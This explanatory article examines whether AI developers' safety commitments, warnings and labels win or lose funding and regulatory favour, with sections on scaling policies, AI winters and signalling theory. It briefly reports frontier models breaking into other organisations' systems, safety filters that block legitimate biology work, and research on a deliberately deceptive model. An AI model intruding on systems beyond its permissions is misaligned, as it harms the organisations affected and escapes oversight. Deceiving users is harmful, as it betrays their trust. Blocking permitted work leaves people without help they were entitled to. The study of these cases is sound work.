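# Safety as a selling point in AI: whether safety commitments help or hurt with funders and regulators

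## What does it mean to use safety as a selling point?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or because a system acts in ways its makers did not intend. The companies that build the most capable systems publish safety policies, warn legislators about the dangers, and describe themselves to investors and job applicants as careful. These companies also compete for money, customers and staff, so what they say about safety has commercial and political effects, including some they may not want.

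People disagree about what those effects are. In 2024, TIME's *Inside Anthropic* presented Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, as betting that safety could be a winning strategy. Others think that public talk of danger scares off funders and attracts regulators, or that it is simply advertising. The disagreement intensified in 2026, when OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed between July and September that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* describes these incidents.

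### Commitments, warnings and labels

A safety commitment is a developer's public promise to do something, or not do it, for the sake of safety. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports an unusually precise one, made by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 30 November 2026. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on its successors. Someone with access to the company's records could check whether it had broken this promise.

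A risk warning is a public statement that AI, including the speaker's own, could cause serious harm. The best-known example is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from May 2023 which says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were among them. The signatories made no promises about their own conduct, so they could go on to train larger models without breaking their word.

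Safety framing means presenting a company, product or research project as being about safety. When researchers present their own work this way, they give it a safety label. In 2023 a Vox reporter watched Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic, plan a version of Claude that would deliberately deceive its users, so that his colleagues could test which training methods removed the deception. Anthropic classed this as alignment research, meaning research on getting AI systems to do what people ask of them. Someone who heard only that the company was building a model that lies might class it differently. A safety label is a claim about the purpose of the work, and funders and colleagues often have little else to judge that purpose by.

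Commitments, warnings and labels are worth distinguishing because they fail in different ways. A developer can break a commitment, a warning may turn out to be exaggerated even if the person who gave it broke no promise, and a label can misdescribe good research. One document often mixes them. In the prospectus for its 2026 share offering, Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks" and also invoked its "Company Purpose", the benefit of humanity, 42 times by the count in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

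### Who speaks, and who listens

Most of the speakers in this debate are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The main ones here are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Independent safety organisations, such as the Center for AI Safety and the model evaluator METR, publish warnings, test models and judge the developers' promises. University researchers study the risks and criticise the companies, but they also apply for grants and may label their own projects as safety work.

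Investors can provide or refuse the capital a developer needs for chips and data centres, and once they own shares they can push for profit. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Vox that when raising money, the company openly told investors that it might be the wrong place for anyone who cared only about returns. Customers bring revenue and can take it elsewhere. Grant-makers, the foundations and public agencies that pay for research, matter most to universities and nonprofits, which have no AI product to sell and so depend heavily on what a funder thinks a project is about.

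Staff have scarce skills, and they can criticize a company publicly when they leave. Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's safety work, quit in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic within weeks, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon also resigned, in 2026, to voice his own concerns, and his post prompted many alarmed messages on social media, according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

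Governments contain two audiences, legislators and the officials who apply the rules. Legislators can pass laws that favour a developer's approach or restrict its business. OpenAI addressed them in June 2026 with a blueprint for a federal framework. Khan (2026) points out in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published it in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Regulators and other officials can offer or withhold approvals, contracts and a place in policy discussions. In August 2026 the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies to discuss the rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy that those rules stayed private.

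The public gives or withholds trust, and its opinion reaches everyone else through elections and sales.

Developers can rarely speak to one of these groups without the others hearing. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of the whole process. The signatories appeared to be addressing customers and the public as well as the government. They wrote that they wanted to develop the technology in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public" (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign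 'super intelligence' accord*), and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg spoke at the White House about public confidence (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

### Responsible scaling policies

Developers make their most detailed commitments in responsible scaling policies, published plans that require stronger safeguards as models gain more dangerous capabilities. METR introduced the idea in 2023. Under its definition, quoted in AISafety.info's *What are responsible scaling policies (RSPs)?*, the developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep releasing or enlarging its models. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023.

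In an "if-then" commitment, the developer names a capability that would be dangerous, tests its models for it, and promises particular safeguards if a model has it. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, was the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical education make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. For models that might cross it, the company required protections called AI Safety Level 3, which it switched on in May 2025. These include programs called classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content, as well as tighter security against theft of the model. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also pledged in the original policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

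Applying such a promise is nearly automatic in principle, but the testing leaves a lot to judgement. Anthropic conceded in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run. These results make it hard to argue that the risk is low, but the tests are too weak to show that it is high. Slower laboratory trials could provide more evidence, but by the time they finish the company has more powerful models. The developer that made the promise therefore also has to decide, on ambiguous evidence, whether its conditions have been met.

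Other developers followed with similar policies under other names, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a policy. All twelve described safeguards on the use of their models. Nine set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight set conditions for halting its development, which is a more demanding commitment. xAI's policy set a condition for halting release but none for halting development.

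Passages within one policy differ in how firmly they commit the company, so reading them all as promises overstates what it has promised. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It kept that split in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, where it writes that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and will publicly grade its progress on them, but it says these are not hard commitments.

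### Four claims about what safety talk does

Executives at companies known for caution are the most open in claiming that safety framing brings in money. Amodei has argued that businesses want to buy models they can easily control and understand, and that the same qualities are necessary to avoid disaster, as Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reported. Critics often believe the claim too, and it makes them suspicious, because a company has a motive to exaggerate its caution if caution sells. Vox observed in 2023 that one could find it rather self-serving of Anthropic to argue that it had to raise billions of dollars to do useful safety research.

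A second claim is that safety commitments win official approval. Developers believe a voluntary policy can earn a government's trust and become a model for law. Anthropic counts it as a success that California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Many academic critics and smaller competitors suspect that the large companies are making promises in exchange for lenient treatment. Nautilus reported that the psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, summed up the White House accord as "We agree not to be regulated".

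The opposing claim, that talk of danger invites regulation or hostility, tends to come from people in the industry who want fast development and light rules. They reason that a company which says its product might kill everyone gives legislators a case for restricting it and opponents a reason to distrust it. Campaigners for binding rules expect much the same effect and welcome it. Officials may also dislike the message. Anthropic blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" for some of the disappointments of its own policy, and Amodei counts a clash with the US Department of War among the stands that have hurt his company.

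The same event can support either claim about government. A law that makes companies publish a safety framework requires little new work from a developer that already has one and more from a developer that has to start from nothing. Whether such a law counts as a reward or a punishment for speaking up about safety depends on how much it requires beyond what the company was already doing.

The last claim, that the safety label distorts research, comes mostly from researchers. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, with the models' general ability. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with general ability and with the amount of computing power used in training. A laboratory can therefore raise its score on such a benchmark by making a bigger model, then report progress on safety. In the paper, safetywashing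 means presenting capability gains as safety gains, but people also use the word for presenting any work or company as safer, or more about safety, than it is. The correlation does not prove that anyone has safetywashed deliberately, but it does mean that a funder who pays for better safety scores may be paying for capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able.

All four claims could be true at once because they concern different audiences. For example, a warning that impresses a job applicant might irritate a senator.

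### Sincerity and usefulness

Arguments about these claims tend to become arguments about whether the speaker is sincere. On the day the 2023 extinction statement came out, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the question of whether it was a marketing ploy. The question is fair, but it concerns the speaker's motives, which are separate from the statement's effect on its audience.

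A safety commitment can be a selling point even when it is sincere. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had a working version of Claude but chose to keep testing it rather than release it. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and set off the AI boom. TIME judged that Anthropic's decision to wait had probably cost it billions of dollars, but also found that many people concerned with AI safety trusted its CEO, Dario Amodei, more because of it. Even if his motives were entirely pure, the decision gave the company a reputation it could use.

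Amodei openly uses safety as a selling point. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits join because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", and it works through his rivals' self-interest, so they do not need to be sincere. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer thezvi likes the mechanism but sees a flaw. Applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may name the practice because it is the expected answer, which would give rivals a false idea of how much it matters to recruits.

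An insincere commitment can still bind. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A company that wrote its framework purely for show now has to follow it, but the company also chooses what the framework contains. thezvi complains that Anthropic has written one framework to satisfy the law and keeps its responsible scaling policy as the real one. Anthropic says it wants the policy to stay focused on the gravest risks and deals with other legal duties in separate documents. Either way, the legal duty applies to the compliance framework, which may promise less than the policy the company is known for. The White House accord's signatories, by contrast, may be entirely sincere, but Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it contains no penalty for a company that abandons it.

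Conduct does not settle the question of motive either. Amodei has listed decisions that lost Anthropic money or influence, such as delaying a model and refusing to sell to companies based in China, but he grants that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that the losses were substantial and sees no scheme behind them, though he thinks other considerations forced several of the decisions. Economists use signalling theory to explain when an audience should believe a claim. It avoids part of the difficulty of judging motive by focusing on what the speaker would lose if the claim were false. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, applies a similar standard to Anthropic's legal pledge to serve the public benefit. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, she says the real test will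 come if keeping the pledge becomes expensive.

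## Why did AI researchers fear that talk of danger would cost them funding?

Many AI researchers expected talk of danger to drive money away long before any company used safety to attract it. Funders had withdrawn from the field twice, in the 1970s and the late 1980s. Both times they were disappointed rather than frightened, because researchers had promised far more than they could deliver. That experience was part of why researchers feared warnings about extremely powerful AI, since anyone who gives such a warning is also predicting that someone will build it.

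### The AI winters

In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the Science Research Council, a public body that funded academic science. He judged that the field had fallen well short of its founders' predictions. Programs that solved small puzzles failed on realistic problems, where the number of combinations grew too quickly for a computer to search. After his report, the council sharply cut its support for AI.

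Hopes rose again in the 1980s, when companies bought expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. These proved costly to maintain and unreliable outside the cases their rules covered, and by the end of the decade interest and funding had declined. Researchers call such a slump an AI winter, and some still worried about another one in 2008.

The researchers who stayed in the field learned to promise less. Most of them worked on narrow AI, software for one kind of task, and only a small group kept pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can reason across many subjects. To the majority, both hopes and fears about machines that outthink people sounded like the boasts that had come before the funding cuts. Such talk might lead funders to expect too much and later pull out, or to think less of the whole field if they didn't believe it.

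Researchers also worried about regulation, because a frightened public may ask for restrictions, and restricted research is harder to fund. Such a backlash could come even when AI is working well, whereas an AI winter comes after AI disappoints people.

### The 2009 panel and the "Scary Idea"

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and asked it to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties" on the subject. The society's president, Eric Horvitz, chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975, during a moratorium on their own experiments, to discuss the risks of splicing genes. The AI researchers felt no such urgency. In the panel's interim report, *AAAI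 Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) noted that AI scientists openly called the pace of progress somewhat disappointing.

The panellists doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, or that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. The panel recommended reassuring the public rather than staying silent. One group suggested telling people about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and about AI's promise for improving human life, and the panel also wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems.

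The interim report mentions no threat to research funding, so it is weak evidence that the panellists were protecting their budgets. They may have meant what they said. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled that the risk warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed "too alarmist" and perhaps over-hyped.

Some of those outside warnings came from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. By 2010 some of its researchers and followers believed that building AGI without something close to a proof of its safety would probably wipe out humanity. Ben Goertzel, who was building an open-source AGI system called OpenCog, attacked this belief in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't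 Buy It)* (2010).

The institute had helped provide the first funding for Goertzel's OpenCog project in 2008, and he had held the title of its director of research. He wrote his essay in response to commenters on a blog post about OpenCog, who told him they hoped the project would fail so that it would not kill everybody.

Goertzel set out what he took to be their argument. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be unlikely to care about people, and human values are complex and easy to get slightly but disastrously wrong. An AGI might also improve itself too fast for anyone to correct it. Unless its makers had proved it friendly, an AGI would therefore probably end up disregarding human beings. Goertzel found the point about random minds fairly plausible and doubted the rest. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but thought nobody had shown that this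 was likely. He also doubted that a proof of safety was feasible, and expected researchers to learn more about safety by building early systems and studying them.

The essay shows how a risk warning can threaten a research programme without any funder or government taking part. Goertzel pointed out that anyone who fully accepted the Scary Idea would have to stop building AGI and publishing theories of how to build it. He thought the idea would be harmful if more people believed it, because advanced AI could cure diseases and every delay would lead to deaths. He did not mention legal bans or lost grants, and he expected technological progress to continue whatever anyone wrote.

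The people issuing the warnings had money troubles too. GiveWell (2010), which evaluates charities for donors, published a post whose writer thought it a shame that many people laughed off the risks of AI. Even so, the writer did not consider the Singularity Institute a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. Bill Hibbard, who studied how to keep AI from harming people, reported in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that his pension supported his research. He hoped that public awareness of the danger would lead governments to pay for work on it, while the cautious researchers feared that such awareness would cost them funding.

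### Baum on scepticism with a motive

Researchers who play down the danger might not believe in it, or they might be worried about their budgets. Seth Baum tried to tell these motives apart in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018), a paper from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which he directs. He distinguishes two kinds of scepticism about superintelligence, which is AI much smarter than humans. Intellectual scepticism aims to understand the question better, while politicised scepticism is doubt expressed in public to achieve something else. The same speaker can have both aims, so the line between them is often unclear.

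Baum describes two motives for politicised scepticism. One is to avoid regulation. From the 1950s, the tobacco industry insisted that the link between smoking and cancer was scientifically unsettled, so that governments would have no grounds to act, and fossil fuel interests later did the same with global warming. An AI company whose profits depended on superintelligence could use the same strategy. The other motive, which Baum considers less common and less well documented, is to protect the field's reputation and funding. He compares AI with nanotechnology, where grand predictions about molecular machines contrast with more modest laboratory work.

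Baum has little evidence that researchers acted on the funding motive. He infers a possible motive from the history of the AI winters and a few public statements. In one, from 2018, the computer scientist Peter Bentley derided beliefs about superintelligence and told readers to marvel at the specialists who create AI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute says in its summary only that some researchers "appear to" profess scepticism for the sake of reputation and funding. Baum also recognised that the motive should be weak during a boom, when AI researchers can easily find work, though those who remember earlier slumps may still feel it.

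Baum reports that in a survey of 45 projects to build AGI, only two dismissed concerns about the risks. This counts against the idea that fear of losing money or freedom commonly led such projects to deny the danger. But the count leaves out any projects that kept quiet about the risks, as nervous researchers might well prefer to do. A parent company can also contradict its own scientists, as ExxonMobil did when its publicity campaigns cast doubt on the climate science that its researchers confirmed.

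Baum concluded that people were using scepticism about superintelligence for political ends much less than scepticism about climate change. He expected the tactic to work well if they took it up, partly because the people who understand AI best also build it, and partly because nobody can test a machine that does not exist yet. He also allowed that the sceptics might be right, and a worry about funding would not make their arguments wrong.

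### "Keep it Quiet"

In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy catalogued objections to worrying about AI and called one of them "Keep it Quiet". People who hold this view think that raising concerns about AI risk may jeopardise research funding, bring on government regulation and perhaps cause another AI winter. They would rather avoid public discussion of the risks and of the abilities that advanced AI may have.

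Yampolskiy sorts the objections into six groups and puts "Keep it Quiet" under bias, alongside the complaint that safety work slows research down. He argues that, in general, people whose careers, funding and stock options depend on unobstructed AI development will find it hard to accept that their product might be unsafe. He says they fear that a small concession could lead to extra costs, a moratorium or a ban.

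That bias may explain why people hold the "Keep it Quiet" view, but their prediction about how funders and governments will react could still be correct. Some people who want more safety work share part of the worry. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists alarmism among the things that could stop society from dealing with the danger. If too many concerns prove unreasonable, the "cry wolf" effect may make the whole subject seem inflammatory. Yampolskiy also acknowledges that, as an AI safety researcher, he would benefit if the field flourished.

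Yampolskiy provides the most direct evidence that researchers feared talk of danger would hurt their funding. In 2016 he and Federico Pistono published a paper on how someone could deliberately create a malevolent AI. Yampolskiy regards this possibility as the strongest argument against the sceptics, because engineers may be able to prevent accidents, but it is much harder to stop a person who wants to cause harm. Although AI was thriving at the time, some senior researchers contacted Yampolskiy and Pistono, concerned about how such a publication might affect the future development and funding of AI research. Yampolskiy does not name them or say how many there were, and he reports no project that lost money because of the paper.

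*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a longer follow-up to Yampolskiy's 2021 survey, collects and answers several versions of the fear that talk of danger would hurt the field. Some researchers worry that frightening stories will turn the public against AI, as happened with genetically modified crops. Others fear losing respectability, or what the survey calls the "giggle factor". One critic, Eray Özkural, worried about bans. He argued that if AI were as dangerous as nuclear war, countries ought to prohibit it, and people would then lose the great benefits he expected from it.

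Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that concealing the risks of AI reduces funding in the long run. They argue that if researchers tell the public only about the benefits and a system then hurts people, the accident will look catastrophic to a public unaware of the risks, which will lose trust in the whole field as well as in the company responsible. Openness, in their view, can steady the field's reputation and potentially bring in more money. They cite nuclear power as a technology whose benefits the world has partly missed because its developers neglected the risks.

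This is plausible, but it relies on analogy. The survey has no figures comparing the funding of candid fields with that of secretive ones. Nuclear power could also support the other side, since public fear of it has contributed to its troubles. The two sides are also partly talking about different periods. A field may gain over twenty years from being honest about its risks, even if a researcher whose grant is up for renewal next spring loses funding.

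How people phrase a warning may also matter. Yampolskiy cites research that found most ways of explaining AI risk to general audiences work and do not backfire. The resulting advice was to refer to credible people and to earlier technologies such as nuclear energy, and to avoid overly vivid disaster scenarios.

### Early attempts to make safety attractive

If researchers resist talk of danger because they expect it to hurt them, one answer is to change their incentives. Baum (2017) takes a psychological approach in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, distinguishing extrinsic measures, the rules and incentives that outsiders impose, from intrinsic measures, which make researchers want to build safe systems.

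Baum thinks a rule's success depends heavily on how people feel about it. Most dog owners clean up after their dogs as the law requires, although the authorities rarely enforce it. By contrast, a ban on burning the American flag might lead more people to burn flags in protest. AI researchers who resent a regulation may likewise look for ways around it. Baum therefore recommends building social norms in favour of safety, choosing messengers whom researchers respect and presenting safe design as appealing.

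Baum suggests that carmakers and armed forces, which want AI that works reliably, could use funding to give researchers a reason to work on safety. He also suggests getting researchers to state publicly that they care about safety. If someone later reminds them that they are not acting accordingly, the discomfort may push them to take safety more seriously, whatever effect the statement has on funders.

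Baum had little earlier research on AI to draw on and took many of his examples from other areas, such as environmental protection. Researchers' opinions seem to have moved in the direction he wanted. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 68% of the machine-learning researchers surveyed wanted the field to give safety a higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016. Part of the difference may come from how the two surveys defined safety, and the figures don't show why opinions changed.

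Yampolskiy proposed a government certificate, "Safe AI Inside", for selected devices as they became smarter. The label would give consumers confidence and raise sales, and he thought safety researchers might earn funding by developing safer products. Supporters of "Keep it Quiet" expected talk of safety to cost the field money, but the certificate would give manufacturers a financial reason to discuss it.

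The certificate would probably require a new public agency, which Yampolskiy compares to the US Food and Drug Administration. People who want silence about danger to keep regulators away are unlikely to welcome one. Yampolskiy also doubts that anyone can prove a capable AI system safe in new surroundings, which he compares to proving that a particular pit bull is safe for everyone. He thinks the most anyone can show is some chance that the system will behave safely. An official label based on such weak evidence could make buyers too confident.

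Even a good certificate would work only under certain conditions. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) sets out the standard economic reasoning. Customers who prefer safer products will pay more for them if they can tell which ones are safer, which gives companies a reason to invest in safety, provided the companies also know how safe their own products are. Even then, the market undervalues harm to bystanders because bystanders are not the ones paying. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that AI buyers still cannot distinguish systems that produce good outcomes from inferior ones marketed in the same terms, so they discount everyone's claims equally. It proposes independent certification, which is similar to the label Yampolskiy had in mind.

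### Did the money leave?

Warnings about AI began to reach a wide public in 2014, when Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk spoke about the danger and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. By May 2023, hundreds of executives and researchers had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk.

Investment in AI grew in those years, and prominent warnings did not bring on another winter. Looking back at the 2009 panel about five years later, Selman described commercial interest from Google, Facebook and Baidu "at a scale never seen before in our field". By 2018 European Union bodies and their industry partners had committed more than 3 billion euros to AI and robotics research, and in late 2022 ChatGPT set off a much larger boom.

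Concern about the risks even attracted some money. Musk donated $10 million in 2015 for work on keeping AI beneficial. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traces that long-running project on AI's effects back to the panel he had commissioned at AAAI.

It is much harder to say how the warnings themselves affected funding. Selman attributes researchers' change of mood mainly to technical progress. After more than fifty years of effort, machines were beginning to see and hear, thanks to neural networks with far more data and computing power. Such progress attracts investors and makes warnings about powerful AI easier to believe, so investment and alarm could rise together without either causing the other.

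Funding might have grown even faster during the boom without the warnings. Or the warnings may have helped, since saying that a technology could end civilisation implies that it will be very powerful. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy mention the possibility that Musk and others sped up AI research by drawing attention to it. Total spending on AI cannot show whether the warnings helped or hurt, because nobody can observe the same decade without them.

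Total spending on AI can also rise while individual researchers lose funding. If a university researcher lost a grant after speaking out about danger while Google hired a hundred engineers, the total would still go up. The senior researchers who wrote to Yampolskiy could therefore have been right that some of their colleagues would lose funding, even if they were wrong about the industry as a whole.

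The years from 2014 to 2023 also didn't test the fear that came from the AI winters. Funders cut their support in the 1970s and 1980s because AI had disappointed them, whereas in this period it repeatedly did things that many experts had not expected so soon. A cautious researcher could still argue that talk of superintelligence raises expectations, and that any future disappointment would then lead to larger funding cuts. The worry about regulation has proved more accurate, since governments did begin to write rules for AI, but investors kept putting money in as they did.

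To isolate the effect of warnings on funding, one would have to compare companies or researchers who were similar in most respects but differed in how openly they spoke about danger. The best-known cases don't allow this comparison. Altman and Hassabis, who both signed the 2023 statement, ran two of the world's best-funded AI laboratories, and investors had many reasons to back them besides what they said about risk.

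## When should an audience believe a safety commitment?

A developer's promise to be careful can attract money or trust only if people believe it, and they usually have little evidence to judge it by. A careless developer wants the same capital, staff and goodwill as a careful one, so it has good reason to make the same promise. Signalling theory gives a condition under which the promise is still worth believing.

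### Costs that separate the careful from the careless

Suppose some developers are careful and others careless, and the audience cannot tell which is which. All of them would gain equally from being believed, perhaps through cheaper capital or easier recruitment, but the promise is a greater burden for the careless ones. A careful developer would have run most of the safety tests anyway, so the promise adds little to its expenses. A careless developer must either do work it would rather skip or break the promise and risk exposure.

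The promise separates the two if its cost to the careful developer is below the benefit of being believed, and its cost to the careless developer is above that benefit:

cost to the careful < benefit of being believed < cost to the careless

Suppose a safety promise brings any developer a benefit of 10, but costs a careful developer 4 and a careless one 12. The careful developer gains 6 by making it. The careless one would lose 2, so it stays silent, and the audience can infer that a developer who makes the promise is careful. Economists call this a costly signal, an action worth taking only for those who have the quality it advertises. A high cost alone is not enough. If the promise cost every developer 9, they would all gain 1 by making it, and the audience would learn nothing.

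Now suppose the developer can withdraw the promise at will. A careless developer can enjoy the benefit for a while and drop the promise when it becomes inconvenient, so its cost of committing falls from 12 to 3. It now gains 7 by committing, more than the careful developer gains. Both commit, so the audience can't use the promise to tell them apart. The promise is now close to cheap talk, a statement that costs the same whether or not it is true. In 2026, for example, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development.

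This also hurts the careful developer, because the benefit of 10 depends on people believing the promise. Once they notice that every developer makes it, they will stop rewarding it.

Competition can also break the condition by making caution too burdensome for careful developers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* notes that a responsible company may have to spend money on testing and research, give up revenue from products it decides not to build, and take longer to reach the market. Delay hurts most when the first company to market gains a lasting advantage. If a race raises the careful developer's cost from 4 to 11, that developer stays silent too, and the audience can't tell it from a careless one. The paper acknowledges that being first may not matter much in AI, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

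### When the evidence is only partial

Few real statements cleanly separate careful developers from careless ones, because some careful companies say nothing and some careless ones say what a careful company would. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives how much such a statement should change a listener's mind.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 developers, 300 are careful and 700 are careless. If 90% of the careful developers and 45% of the careless ones make a certain safety statement, 270 careful and 315 careless developers make it. About 46% of the 585 developers making the statement are therefore careful. Hearing it should raise a listener's estimate that a developer is careful from 30% to 46%, which is a real improvement, but the developer is still more likely to be careless than careful.

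Silence is more revealing in this example. Only 30 careful companies say nothing, against 385 careless ones, so a silent company has about a 7% chance of being careful. This may be one reason so many developers publish some kind of safety policy. Having one proves little, but once most careful companies have one, a company without one looks bad.

How much a safety statement should change an audience's mind depends on how much more likely careful developers are to make it than careless ones. Suppose 30% of developers are careful, and 90% of them make the statement, twice the rate among careless developers. If only 9% of careless developers made it, because lying had worse consequences for them, the statement would raise the probability that a developer is careful to 81%. If 90% of careless developers made it, the probability would stay at 30%.

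Listeners also begin with different beliefs about how many developers are careful. An investor who thought that 60% were should be 75% confident that the company is careful after hearing the original statement, while an official who started at 10% should be only 18% confident. They can agree about how informative the statement is and still disagree about whether to trust the company. All these figures are invented. Nobody has measured what share of AI developers are careful, and people would disagree about what counts as careful.

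### Beneficence signalling

An audience can observe much more than a company's promises. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) uses the term "beneficence signaling" for all the ways AI developers can express that their technology and their way of building it are good for society. Agreeing to an audit, a score on a fairness test, or a conspicuous silence can each be such a signal, and the company does not choose which of its actions other people treat as evidence.

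Rosenstock first asks how easy a signal is to fake. Some gazelles leap high when they see a predator, which a slow or sick animal would struggle to do. Poisonous frogs warn predators off with bright colours, but harmless frogs can be brightly coloured too. Most signals fall between these two in how hard they are to fake. Attaching a cost to a signal that can be faked can keep it honest, provided the cost does not also deter honest senders. Rosenstock regards cost and difficulty of faking as two ways of looking at the same thing. She cites an earlier mathematical model in which players who had cheated a partner could apologise, and cooperation could develop if apologies were either costly or hard to fake. This result depended on the same players meeting repeatedly and on some of them being willing to risk trusting an apology.

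In October 2026, thezvi reproduced Dario Amodei's list of decisions that cost Anthropic business. These decisions can be read as costly signals. Anthropic's filters against biological misuse block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them, and competitors advertise their own looser rules. Anthropic also had its Mythos models in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners, for cyberdefence, until their general release in June. Amodei thinks this delay probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months.

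These losses count as evidence only to the extent that a careless company would have refused to accept them. The filters are fairly good evidence, since rivals chose differently and won customers by doing so. The delay is harder to interpret, because a careless company might also have held back a model with strong hacking abilities if it feared lawsuits or an angry government. thezvi's view that other considerations forced some of Anthropic's decisions matters because a decision that any company would have made in the circumstances is little evidence about the company that made it.

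A signal's usefulness also depends on context. The employees who draft a company's ethical principles may be sincere, and Rosenstock would call the document an honest statement of their intentions. It may still be useless for predicting what the company will do, because the drafters may not control its budget or release dates.

Vague language makes it easier to mislead people without lying outright. A customer will notice if a shopkeeper sells a 2-kilogram bag of rice as 5 kilograms, but small changes to a loosely defined unit may go unnoticed for years. Safety promises are full of loosely defined terms. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the European Union's code of practice calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access to models without specifying what that means. Two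 companies could both claim to comply while offering very different levels of access.

Rosenstock expects that once customers or officials reward a particular test score, companies will find ways to raise it without becoming safer, making it a weaker signal of safety. The paper's example is a colonial bounty on dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. Using several different measures should help, since a company would have to fake them all.

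Rosenstock's framework is theoretical, and the paper does not test it on AI companies. Its most useful point is that a commitment's credibility depends on who is listening and what they believe about the speaker.

### When investors reward what a government punishes

The same statement can mean different things to different audiences, and they may respond to it in opposite ways. Suppose investors will pay 10 for a public commitment that costs a careful developer 4 and a careless one 8. Both developers make it, so investors can't use it to tell them apart. Then a government that dislikes such commitments starts penalising every developer that makes one, perhaps by withholding contracts.

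| Government penalty | Careful developer's net gain | Careless developer's net gain | Who commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | Both |
| 4 | 2 | −2 | Careful only |
| 7 | −1 | −5 | Neither |

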